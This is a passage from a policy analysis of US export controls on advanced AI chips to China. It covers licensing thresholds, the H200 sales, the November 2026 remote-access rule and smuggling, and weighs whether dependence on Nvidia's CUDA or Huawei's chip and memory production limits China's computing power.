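| Chip | Score (TPP) | Links, both directions (GB/s) | Licence for China under the 2022 thresholds | Under the 2023 thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

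The H20 has only 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, but it has the same links and about 20% more memory bandwidth. This makes it poor for training but good for generating answers. The government closed this gap in April 2025 by requiring a licence for the H20 too. It later agreed to grant licences, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, agreed to give it 15% of the revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*.

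The controls also spread beyond China. Before November 2026, suppliers needed a licence to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, and to companies anywhere in the world with Chinese headquarters or a Chinese parent company, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

### Memory and the tools for making chips

Other rules restrict what Huawei needs to make its own accelerators. In December 2024 BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory that sit beside an accelerator's processor. The threshold was low enough to cover every kind then in production. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes the aim as delaying China's development of advanced AI and its own chip industry.

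The October 2022 rule restricted equipment for making advanced processors and memory. A companion rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), revised those restrictions a year later. For processors, the restrictions begin at roughly the 14- and 16-nanometre generations, introduced around 2014. Japan and the Netherlands, which make much of the equipment, have their own controls.

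A Chinese company could also have its chips made abroad through a third party. BIS therefore presumes that advanced chips from a foreign factory are controlled AI chips unless the factory can show otherwise. The November 2026 rule leaves factories fewer ways to do this, which creates difficulties for some designers with no connection to China. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that Israeli companies cannot qualify as "authorized" designers, so those without earlier approval face immediate disruption.

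These controls limit the number and speed of Huawei's chips. They do little to stop Huawei from improving CANN or its communication library, which its engineers can do without American equipment.

### Are CUDA and Nvidia's networks controlled?

CUDA appears to be largely outside the chip controls. The software they cover is mainly for designing or making restricted chips, whereas customers use CUDA to program chips they already have. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists "associated software and technology" among the items the November rule covers. It is unclear whether that phrase includes any part of CUDA.

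Freely published software is hard to restrict. US export regulations generally exempt software that anyone can obtain and pass on without restriction, such as PyTorch, Triton and Nvidia's NCCL. CUDA is a borderline case because anyone can download it but Nvidia's licence limits redistribution. A ban on publishing source code would probably face a constitutional challenge, since a federal appeals court held in Junger v. Daley (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code. It would also come too late for existing versions, which Chinese companies have already downloaded.

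The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, restricted exports of the parameters of the most powerful AI models but exempted published parameters. The Trump administration never enforced the rule.

Software that needs a key or a paid subscription is easier to control because the supplier can cut a customer off. In May 2025 the US government told the leading makers of chip-design software that they needed export licences to supply China, then lifted the restriction in July. CUDA needs no key, so Nvidia can't cut customers off in the same way. The government could require export licences for new versions of CUDA, which would matter most to customers with new Nvidia chips.

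A bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in January 2025 would have banned exports of AI technology and intellectual property to China, possibly including CUDA. In 2023, several members of Congress asked the Commerce Department to restrict American work with Chinese companies on RISC-V, an open standard for processors. Neither proposal has become law.

Networking equipment has no threshold like the one for chips, but several rules can still cover it:

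- A server or rack that contains restricted chips needs a licence as a whole, including the NVLink switches inside it.
- Under the 2022 rule, a supplier needs a licence for any item subject to US export rules, down to a cable, if it knows that the item is for a Chinese supercomputer. The definition covers a machine with 100,000 TFLOP/s on 64-bit numbers, or 200,000 on 32-bit numbers, in a space of about 1,200 cubic metres. Between 1,500 and 3,000 H100s would reach that, depending on which of their speeds one counts.
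- Companies on the Entity List, such as Huawei and iFLYTEK, need their suppliers to get a licence for nearly everything, including an ordinary Ethernet switch.
- An older entry in the control list covers some equipment for combining separate computers over fast external links, though it leaves out network cards.

A Chinese company that is not on the Entity List can generally buy American Ethernet switches for a modest cluster, but a supplier selling switches for a large cluster has to ask how the buyer will use them.

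### The H200 licences

In December 2025 President Trump announced that he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but 141 GB of memory instead of 80. In January 2026 BIS issued a rule under which it reviews licence applications for such sales case by case, instead of normally refusing them. The rule applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify, but the B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, does not.

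Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions for H200 exports to China. Exports could not reduce the production capacity available to American customers, and shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity shipped for use in the United States. Chinese buyers had to follow export compliance procedures, and a third party had to test the chips in the United States. Because the chips entered the country for testing, the government could charge a 25% tariff when they arrived from Taiwan.

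Some of the buyers had a chance to comment on these conditions. According to a congressional summary of testimony by Tim Teter, Nvidia's top lawyer, the Commerce Department shared its proposed conditions with Nvidia, which asked Alibaba and ByteDance for edits and passed on their position (The Straits Times, *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*, 2026). It is unclear whether the department adopted any of their changes.

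BIS then approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Even if all of them were H200s, the slower of the two kinds, they would have about 1.7 times the computing power of all the Huawei Ascend chips in Epoch AI's estimate for 2025.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in mid-July that H200 exports to China had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). Beijing now controlled how many chips entered the country. In August it let ByteDance and Tencent import some H200s under its own case-by-case licences. The US allowance was reportedly up to 100,000 chips for each company, but each had to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

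By November several large Chinese internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each, and about 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong, according to Reuters reporting in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the stored chips lacked only Beijing's permission. Beijing wants its companies to depend less on American technology, and it was holding back chips with slightly more total computing power than Huawei produced in 2025.

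Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed H100-generation products to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October, about 2% of its revenue. At an illustrative price of $30,000 per chip, that would be 80,000 chips, while the 600,000 reportedly in Hong Kong would cost $18 billion. Unless the 600,000 figure is too high, Nvidia had probably not recorded most of those chips as sales that quarter.

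On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company was no longer shipping these products to China and had no plans to resume. She gave no reason, but American scrutiny, Beijing's refusals and the stock already in Hong Kong could each explain the halt.

### Renting Nvidia's chips abroad

According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had long advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. Chinese companies could therefore use data centres in Malaysia or Singapore to rent chips that nobody could have sent them without a licence.

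Renting also lets them stay on CUDA. An engineer in Beijing who logs into a cluster of B200s in Malaysia can use the same PyTorch code, FlashAttention kernels and NCCL settings as on the company's older Nvidia chips at home, so the porting cost F from the earlier example is zero. The data centre's operator manages the NVLink racks and the InfiniBand network.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from overseas rental and another 7% from smuggled chips, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*.

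### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released an interim rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule.

The main provision applies to data centres in any foreign country. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 H100s or H200s. That is equivalent to about 330 B200s.

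A cluster of 750 H100s is small by current standards. If Moonshot did use 4,500 Blackwells for Kimi K3, their total TPP was more than ten times the limit. But 750 H100s are still enough to train a model like DeepSeek-V3 in about five months, since its training took about 2.7 million GPU-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP.

BIS adds together "linked" data centres that share resources and workloads, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing one large job between buildings. Unconnected sites count separately, but a company could use several of them only to answer users' requests, not to run one large training job across them. The rule therefore probably restricts training more effectively than inference.

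Suppliers must now obtain information about how a data centre checks its customers, including whether people or companies from the restricted countries own or control any of those customers. If the operator cannot or will not provide this information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows about a prohibited use. An American or Singaporean customer can also trigger the rule if it trains models for a Chinese company.

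The rule also applies to chips already abroad. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an operator needs a licence if it starts using installed chips to provide restricted access. Operators that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get one. Data centres that American companies run abroad are not exempt. But the rule concerns exports and transfers in foreign countries, so it does not seem to cover a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States.

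The main exemption is for computing used only in "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content. A company such as ByteDance could use the exemption for TikTok's video recommendations if the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. BIS may find it hard to verify that the computing is used only for recommendations, because the same GPUs can rank videos during the day and train a language model at night.

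A separate provision requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS sees an unusually high risk that chips sent to these countries will go on to China. Recipients with a US headquarters or parent company are exempt if the supplier reports its shipments every month. The law firm Holland & Knight also lists a requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved entities. Other law firms list only the five countries, perhaps because the Emirates already needed licences under earlier rules.

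Neither provision is a ban. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) stresses that data centres in allied countries can still buy American chips, and BIS will review licence applications case by case. The effect on Chinese laboratories will depend heavily on how many licences BIS grants.

The rule may also be challenged in court. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it explicit power over cloud computing, but Congress has not passed the bill. WilmerHale therefore questions whether BIS has the legal authority for every part of the rule. BIS argues that an older rule already required a licence if a Chinese company was to use more than half of a data centre's computing power. Nvidia seems to have applied a similar limit. According to Tom's Hardware's *China threatens 'countermeasures'*, it had told data-centre operators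 that more than half of their business must come from non-Chinese companies.

### Smuggling and China's response

Restricted chips also reach China without a licence. *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* traces nearly 400 Nvidia servers to three companies in China through corporate filings. At the usual eight chips per server, that is about 3,200 chips. Most of the servers contained H100s or H200s, and 28 contained Blackwells. The three companies have ties to Alice Huang, a former executive of the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, which US authorities have investigated since 2024 on suspicion of smuggling. Head Topics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO* reports that the United States put Megaspeed and its Thai and Malaysian subsidiaries on a trade blacklist in late November. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

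China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures within days of the November rule and said the rule violated understandings between the two presidents. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but China's account of the meeting does not mention chips, as CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* points out. The following week China extended its suspension of export curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers need. Letting the suspension lapse would have been an easy way to retaliate. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, said China was being patient but might still act.

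US policy could also loosen again. CNA reported that, in the week of the summit, Trump raised the possibility of letting China buy Blackwells in two or three years, when newer chips have overtaken them. Nvidia's board has reinstated Huang, who favours sales to China, after Trump intervened on his behalf. There has been no report that H200 shipments have resumed.

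## Whether dependence on Nvidia's software makes the controls last

US policy has alternated between blocking Nvidia's chips and licensing some for China, partly because people disagree about how the controls and CUDA affect each other. Some researchers think dependence on CUDA makes the controls more effective. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, argues that the controls destroy this dependence, while US officials have defended sales of older chips as a way to preserve it. Others think software matters much less than the number of chips Huawei can make.

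### Lock-in strengthens the controls

This argument assumes that Chinese laboratories that cannot get Nvidia's chips have to use domestic ones, and that domestic chips do less work than their specifications suggest because their software and networks are weaker. If both assumptions are true, the controls reduce China's computing power by more than a count of chips would show.

Blablová and Rahman made a version of this argument in July 2025. They looked at 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 and found that developers had trained more than 90% of them on Western hardware. They expected Chinese companies to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years, and to face higher costs when they had to use domestic ones. But they thought the main reason was probably that China could not make enough chips, and that software was the second reason.

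The premise that Nvidia's software is hard to replace is getting weaker. Huawei reported raising its model FLOPs utilization (MFU) on Pangu Ultra MoE from 19% to 41%, and DeepSeek has published fast kernels for Huawei's Ascend 950. HiSilicon, Huawei's chip-design company, says that leading AI laboratories consider CUDA less important than they did two years ago, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*. HiSilicon has an interest in saying so, but DeepSeek's published kernels support at least part of the claim.

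Laboratories don't have to use domestic chips when they can rent or smuggle Nvidia's, and lock-in gives them more reason to try. A company with CUDA code doesn't have to port it if it gets a smuggled Blackwell, so it will pay more for one than a company whose code already runs on Ascend. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* describes leaked minutes of a meeting between DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and investors. Liang reportedly said that the big internet companies needed Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek did, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". DeepSeek has not confirmed that the document is genuine, according to Feng (2026), *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*. If the remark is accurate, lock-in makes the controls more painful for companies that obey them but also harder to enforce.

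### The controls destroy lock-in

Huang argues that a software platform improves when many people use it, as CUDA did. Chinese developers used Nvidia's platform because it was the best available. The controls removed that option, so these developers now write kernels and report bugs for Huawei. Huawei also gets the revenue, which it can spend on better chips and software.

In April 2026 Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). A month later Nvidia said it had "largely conceded" that market to Huawei, according to a CNBC report cited in Bruegel's *Stack battles*.

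Nvidia has lost most of its position in China. It had about 90% of the market before the controls, and Huang put its share at 50% in May 2025. Huawei's Eric Xu said after the company's September 2026 conference that Ascend chips were now outselling Nvidia's in China. Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc* notes that this is Huawei's own estimate and that nobody has independently checked it. Analysts expect Chinese chips to supply 90% of the domestic market, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*.

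*Stack battles* partly supports Huang's view. It lists four gains for Huawei's software in the past two years: open-source code with state-backed contributors, compatibility with PyTorch, popular models that run on Ascend, and a protected home market. But the controls account for only some of these gains, and the paper treats China's ability to close the gap with CUDA as uncertain.

Huang's critics reply that Beijing would have built a rival to CUDA anyway. Patel and colleagues argue that China wants control of every layer of AI, from chips to finished models, and compare this with its exclusion of Google in the 2010s. In The Star's *Huawei’s top scientist warns of chip limit Nvidia will soon face* (2026), a Huawei scientist named Liao similarly says that China and the United States must each build a complete manufacturing and supply chain to survive, even if they avoid serious clashes.

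The historical evidence is mixed. Huawei introduced CANN in 2019, three years before the chip controls, but the United States put Huawei on its Entity List that same year. ServerNews reports that China took emergency measures in 2025 after the United States blocked sales of the H20, and that officials began pushing companies towards domestic chips. The controls therefore probably sped up a policy that China would have pursued anyway.

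Huang's argument also assumes that Huawei can supply the customers it has gained. A programmer who can get neither a Blackwell nor an Ascend does not improve CANN. US restrictions on Nvidia's chips send developers to Huawei, but US restrictions on memory and chipmaking equipment limit how many of them Huawei can serve.

Finally, Nvidia used to earn 20 to 25% of its revenue in China, but it has lost less money than that share suggests. Demand elsewhere has exceeded what it can make, so it could sell the same production to other customers. Losing Chinese sales would matter more to its research budget if demand elsewhere fell.

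### Selling older chips keeps China on CUDA

Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the H200 licences in January 2026. He said selling the chip to China under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to Financial Express.

For this to work, Chinese companies must be able and willing to buy the chips, and buying them must keep their programmers on CUDA. That dependence must also be worth more to the United States than the computing power it gives up by allowing the sales. Both this case and Huang's assume that developers write software for the hardware they can get.

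Just Security's *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* accepts that CUDA creates some dependence but argues that it doesn't last. The article compares a chip to a generator, whose maker has no control over it after the sale, whereas a utility company can raise its price or cut off the power. Similarly, a Chinese company can train a model on H200s while its engineers prepare the next one for Ascend.

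The article's examples, Google and Anthropic, show that a company can leave Nvidia, though Anthropic still uses Nvidia's GPUs as well. Most Chinese companies, however, cannot design their own chips as Google did, or get as many rival chips and as much help from their makers as Anthropic does. A small Chinese company with few kernel engineers might well stay on CUDA for years if it could.

The article is more convincing on incentives, because US policy gives Chinese companies a reason to leave Nvidia. Suppose, for illustration, that a company would lose $20 million if it were cut off from Nvidia for a year, and it puts the chance of that at one in four each year. It should be willing to spend up to $5 million a year on a working Ascend version of its software, even if it never uses that version. Xu made the same point when he said Chinese accelerators are less powerful but their supply is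 guaranteed. Nvidia's halt of H200 shipments in November 2026 probably strengthened this reasoning.

Selling chips to China can keep developers there on CUDA only if the chips are delivered, and Beijing has also restricted imports, which left about 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said China had largely refused to accept H200s even before Nvidia stopped sending them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

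Beijing's refusal could be a way to bargain for better chips. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire called Beijing's earlier refusal of the H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic". Washington then offered the H200, which does arithmetic more than six times as fast as the H20, but Beijing let in only small numbers. It may be holding out for Blackwell chips, but a wish to protect Huawei's market explains the refusal at least as well.

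The policy could also give China a lot of computing power. McGuire calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would have provided more computing power than China could produce domestically in any year before 2028 or 2029. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance had shared them equally, each could have built a data centre nearly three times as powerful as the largest then operating. The government approved fewer than a third as many chips, but if Beijing had let in all the approved chips, Chinese laboratories would have benefited whether or not their programmers kept using CUDA.

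### Chip and memory production sets the limit

McGuire and Liang have very different aims, but both think Huawei's main problem is production. McGuire argues that the controls work because China cannot make enough good chips, so the United States should keep them in place. According to 聯合新聞網, Liang told investors that production capacity was the only remaining problem and that Nvidia could not stop Chinese chips from replacing its own.

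GameStar's *»Nvidia schaufelt sich sein eigenes Grab«* reports Liang's estimate that training a model as large as the leading American ones would take about 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300s or 200,000 Ascend 950s, not counting research. Huawei had allotted DeepSeek about 16,000 Ascends, or 8% of the number needed. Liang said it hardly mattered whether Huawei's systems cost 50%, 100% or even 200% more than Nvidia's, which is a reasonable view for a buyer with no legal access to the GB300.

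Liang's claim that production is the *only* problem is harder to accept. He was trying to raise money from investors who, ChinaTalk reports, asked more questions about training on domestic chips than about anything else. DeepSeek had already failed to complete a training run on Ascend in 2025, and Liang himself expected it to take up to a year to prove that the software for Chinese chips worked. He may be right about the Ascend 950, but DeepSeek has not yet published a training run that would show it.

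McGuire's production estimates are below. His high case assumes that Huawei makes twice as many chips each year as in his median case, so its share of computing power also doubles.

| Year | Huawei's chips, median case | Huawei's chips, high case | Nvidia's chips | Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 400,000 | 800,000 | 4.5 million | About 2.5 to 5% |
| 2026 | 1 million | 2 million | 6.75 million | About 2 to 4% |
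| 2027 | 2 million | 4 million | 10.1 million | About 1 to 2% |

McGuire's high case of 800,000 chips for 2025 now looks more realistic than he suggested. He described it as double the highest public estimate, but Patel and colleagues had forecast 805,000 three months earlier, and Epoch AI later arrived at a similar number. Even so, Huawei's share would have been only about 5%. Epoch AI puts Huawei's 2026 share at less than 4%, which is consistent with McGuire's range.

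Huawei's share falls in these forecasts even though its production rises, because Nvidia's chips improve faster. Epoch AI rates Huawei's Ascend 950 at roughly half the performance of Nvidia's H100 from 2022. It expects Nvidia's best chip in 2027 to be about 17.5 times as powerful on paper as Huawei's, and Huawei to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030. Liang estimated a smaller gap of about two years.

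Some of McGuire's forecasts are out of date. He expected the Ascend 960, Huawei's first chip more powerful than the H200, in the last quarter of 2027. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei has since moved the training version forward by three quarters, but also that Huawei admitted it could not make enough chips to meet demand. An earlier launch helps little if Huawei can make only a small number of them.

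### How memory holds back Huawei

Huawei and SMIC, the Chinese company that makes most of Huawei's processors, are about five years behind TSMC in manufacturing, according to Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026). Huawei says a new method will let it make 1.4-nanometre chips by 2031, while TSMC plans to mass-produce them in 2028. This would narrow the gap to three years, but nobody has yet shown that the method works at that scale.

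Patel and colleagues argued in September 2025 that SMIC would soon make enough processors and that memory would become the tighter limit on production. They estimated that China had obtained 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory, enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs at about eight stacks each. Samsung had sent seven million of those stacks in the month between the US announcing its memory controls and enforcing them. They expected Huawei to use up the foreign supply by the end of 2025.

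Huawei would then depend on Chinese memory. Patel and colleagues forecast that CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary memory, would produce about two million memory stacks in 2026. Each chip needs eight, so this is enough for 250,000 Ascend 910Cs, the low end of their forecast of 250,000 to 300,000. They thought Huawei could make more than five million without the memory shortage, so the shortage would cut its output by a factor of at least 17.

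By November 2026 no Chinese company could make high-bandwidth memory in large volumes, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026). The Chinese company CXMT had sent samples of one type, HBM3E, to several chip designers and planned limited production by the end of the year. Only about 20 to 30% of its stacks worked, compared with about 70% at South Korea's SK hynix.

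Huawei has nevertheless shipped Ascend 950s with memory that it designed itself, but it does not say who makes the memory. Huawei could have an undisclosed Chinese supplier or be using stockpiled foreign parts, and outsiders cannot rule out either. Estimates of its 2027 output are especially uncertain as a result, because a supplier could expand production while a stockpile would run out.

Huawei's next memory design, for the Ascend 960, is more ambitious. iXBT reports that the chip will have 288 GB of memory with a bandwidth of 9,600 GB/s, compared with 8,000 GB/s for Nvidia's B300. Huawei bonds whole wafers of memory on top of one another, which makes it harder to discard faulty parts before assembly. For example, if 90% of the parts on each of five wafers worked and faults were independent, 59% of the finished stacks would have no faulty layer. The 960 also uses twice as much memory as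 the Ascend 950DT, so Huawei would have to double its memory supply to make the same number of chips.

The limit could still loosen fairly quickly. If CXMT raised its yield from 25% to SK hynix's 70%, it would get 2.8 times as many working stacks from the same wafers. CXMT is also building a plant in Shanghai to package high-bandwidth memory. The argument that production sets the limit is strong for 2026 and 2027, but after that it depends on how well the memory and equipment controls hold.

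### What better software could add

A calculation with illustrative figures shows why production usually matters more than software. Suppose Huawei's customers have 500,000 chips and reach an MFU of 30%, while Nvidia's customers reach 40%. The table sets the useful computing power of the original 500,000 chips at 100.

| Change | Chips | MFU | Useful computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500,000 | 30% | 100 |
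| Software as good as Nvidia's | 500,000 | 40% | 133 |
| Twice as many chips | 1 million | 30% | 200 |
| Ten times as many chips | 5 million | 30% | 1,000 |

Matching Nvidia's software would increase the computing output of Huawei's chips by a third, as much as adding about 167,000 chips. Huawei can make that gain only once. It may be able to improve its software further, but Nvidia can usually make similar improvements. Adding chips has no such limit, as long as the network can keep them supplied with data.

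Better software would add more if Huawei's customers started from a lower MFU. Raising MFU from 19%, Huawei's first result with Pangu Ultra MoE, to 40% would slightly more than double useful output. If Ascends work 80% of the time and H100s 90%, as in the earlier comparison, matching Nvidia on both MFU and working time would add 50%, instead of the third from MFU alone. These gains are valuable but small next to the factor of 17 that Patel and colleagues attributed to memory.

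This calculation also helps to separate the four arguments. If poor software only lowers MFU, lock-in strengthens the controls only modestly, and Huawei's new users can remove only a modest obstacle by improving CANN. In that case, selling H200s to preserve lock-in looks like a poor trade. If Huawei's 2025 chips had the computing power of 530,000 H100s, as Epoch AI estimates, a one-third improvement would add the equivalent of about 177,000 H100s. The H200s in Hong Kong would add more than three times as much.

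### When software matters more than a third

MFU measures how fast a working job runs, so it doesn't count cases where the software keeps a job from starting or working.

A training run can fail outright. Suppose a laboratory needs three full attempts to get one usable model on Ascend, but one on Nvidia's chips. If MFU is 30% on Ascend and 40% on Nvidia, each Ascend would do three quarters as much work per hour as an Nvidia chip if every run succeeded. The two failed attempts reduce that to a quarter as much useful work. If the same fault recurs on every attempt, more chips do not help. The example overstates the usual loss, because checkpoints usually save part of a failed run, but DeepSeek's experience in 2025 shows that the problem is real.

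A shortage of engineers can also limit how many models a laboratory can port to Ascend. One Beijing engineer estimated that porting Kimi K3 takes ten engineers six months. At that rate, a laboratory with 20 engineers who can do this work could port four models a year, so it could not train six different designs in that time, however many chips it had. DeepSeek's published kernels and AI coding tools should ease this shortage, especially for companies whose models resemble DeepSeek's.

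Delays matter because leading models improve quickly. McGuire cites an estimate that the computing power used to train them has grown by a factor of about 4.2 a year since 2018, so it doubles roughly every six months. A laboratory whose port takes six months would release a model trained with about half as much computing power as the newest leading models, assuming it could otherwise have kept pace. This gap is bigger than the one-third difference in MFU.

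The delay can also build up. If a laboratory normally trains a new model every six months and each port adds three, in three years it finishes four models instead of six, and the fourth is a year late. If a separate team can port one model while the researchers develop the next, the delay stays at three months. Large companies can afford such a team more easily than universities and small start-ups, so poor software probably concentrates Chinese AI research in fewer organizations.

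### How long Chinese laboratories are delayed

Whether the controls last depends on what they are meant to achieve. They can delay individual laboratories, limit China's total computing power, or affect Nvidia's position in other countries. Dependence on CUDA affects each of these differently.

Software contributes most to delays at individual laboratories. A company that loses access to Nvidia has to port its model and check the results before it can use Ascend chips, even if it has a large supply of them. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that the November rule on overseas data centres "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. Companies that rented Blackwells may face both a chip shortage and the porting work that renting had let them avoid.

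This delay should shrink as more laboratories finish their first ports. Liang told investors that training on domestic chips was a major priority and that he expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. If DeepSeek trains a leading model on those chips and publishes its methods, other laboratories could avoid many of its mistakes.

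If Washington later allowed sales of better chips, a laboratory whose software already ran on Ascend chips could buy Nvidia's for speed without depending on them as it did before the controls. The software part of the delay is therefore temporary. Each time the controls force a company to port its software, they reduce the delay that switching away from Nvidia can cause later.

### Limits on total Chinese computing power

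Production and imports largely determine how much computing power China has. Huawei cannot make up for missing memory by improving CANN, and even a perfect version of CANN would leave Huawei's output at a few per cent of Nvidia's. Limits on China's total computing power should therefore last about as long as the controls on memory and chipmaking equipment work, whether or not Chinese programmers leave CUDA.

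Comparing Huawei's output with Nvidia's worldwide output can understate what China could do on a single project. In McGuire's median case, Huawei makes 500,000 Ascend 950s in 2026 and as many 910Cs. The 200,000 that Liang wanted for one very large model would be 40% of those 950s. The government could in principle direct that many to one laboratory, leaving far fewer for everyone else. The controls therefore limit how many such projects China can run at once more reliably than they prevent any single one.

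Chinese companies can also get around a limit on domestic production by renting chips abroad, which is why the November rule matters. If BIS enforces it strictly, total Chinese computing power will depend more on Huawei's memory supply. If BIS grants many licences, or Beijing admits the H200s in Hong Kong, the limit will loosen much faster than it could through better Ascend software.

### Nvidia's position outside China

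Huang's warning is partly about other countries. If Huawei builds a good platform in China, it could later sell that platform elsewhere in Asia, the Middle East and Latin America, where governments and companies might adopt CANN as they once adopted CUDA. DeepSeek's free models, which run on both Nvidia's and Huawei's chips, would make that easier.

For now Huawei has few chips to sell abroad. Xu said the company could not meet demand even in China and did not plan a large expansion overseas, although ServerNews reports that it supplies a limited number of foreign customers. As of December 2025, McGuire had found no evidence of any large AI cluster outside China that a Chinese company owned and operated. Potential customers also run a legal risk, because using some Ascend chips anywhere in the world may violate US rules.

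McGuire calculated that 35,000 Nvidia GB300s intended for the United Arab Emirates had half the computing power of all the Huawei AI chips made in China in 2025. Using Epoch AI's higher estimate of Huawei's output, the figure is about a sixth. In either case, Huawei would have had to divert a large share of its chips from Chinese customers to match this one foreign order.

But Huawei could become a serious competitor in a few countries without matching Nvidia's total output. In McGuire's high case, Huawei makes four million Ascend 950s in 2027. If it exported 5% of them, those 200,000 chips would have about the same computing power as 100,000 H100s, slightly more than the Emirates' GB300s provide. A government that wanted a supplier outside American control might accept slower chips and immature software, especially if Huawei sent engineers with them.

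The November rule could create some of this demand, because foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies may have to give up either those customers or Nvidia's latest chips. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule might reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the next year, according to The Vanguard USA. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the rule would not affect total revenue because other customers were waiting for the same chips. Both could be right about the immediate effect, since Nvidia can replace lost sales to one group of data centres with sales to another.

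In the longer term, the data centres that lose access could become Huawei's first large foreign customers. That depends on whether Huawei obtains enough memory to supply them and whether the US government penalises companies that buy Huawei's chips. Until then, Google, Amazon and AMD challenge Nvidia's hold on software outside China more than Huawei does, because they can buy foreign memory and have TSMC make their chips.
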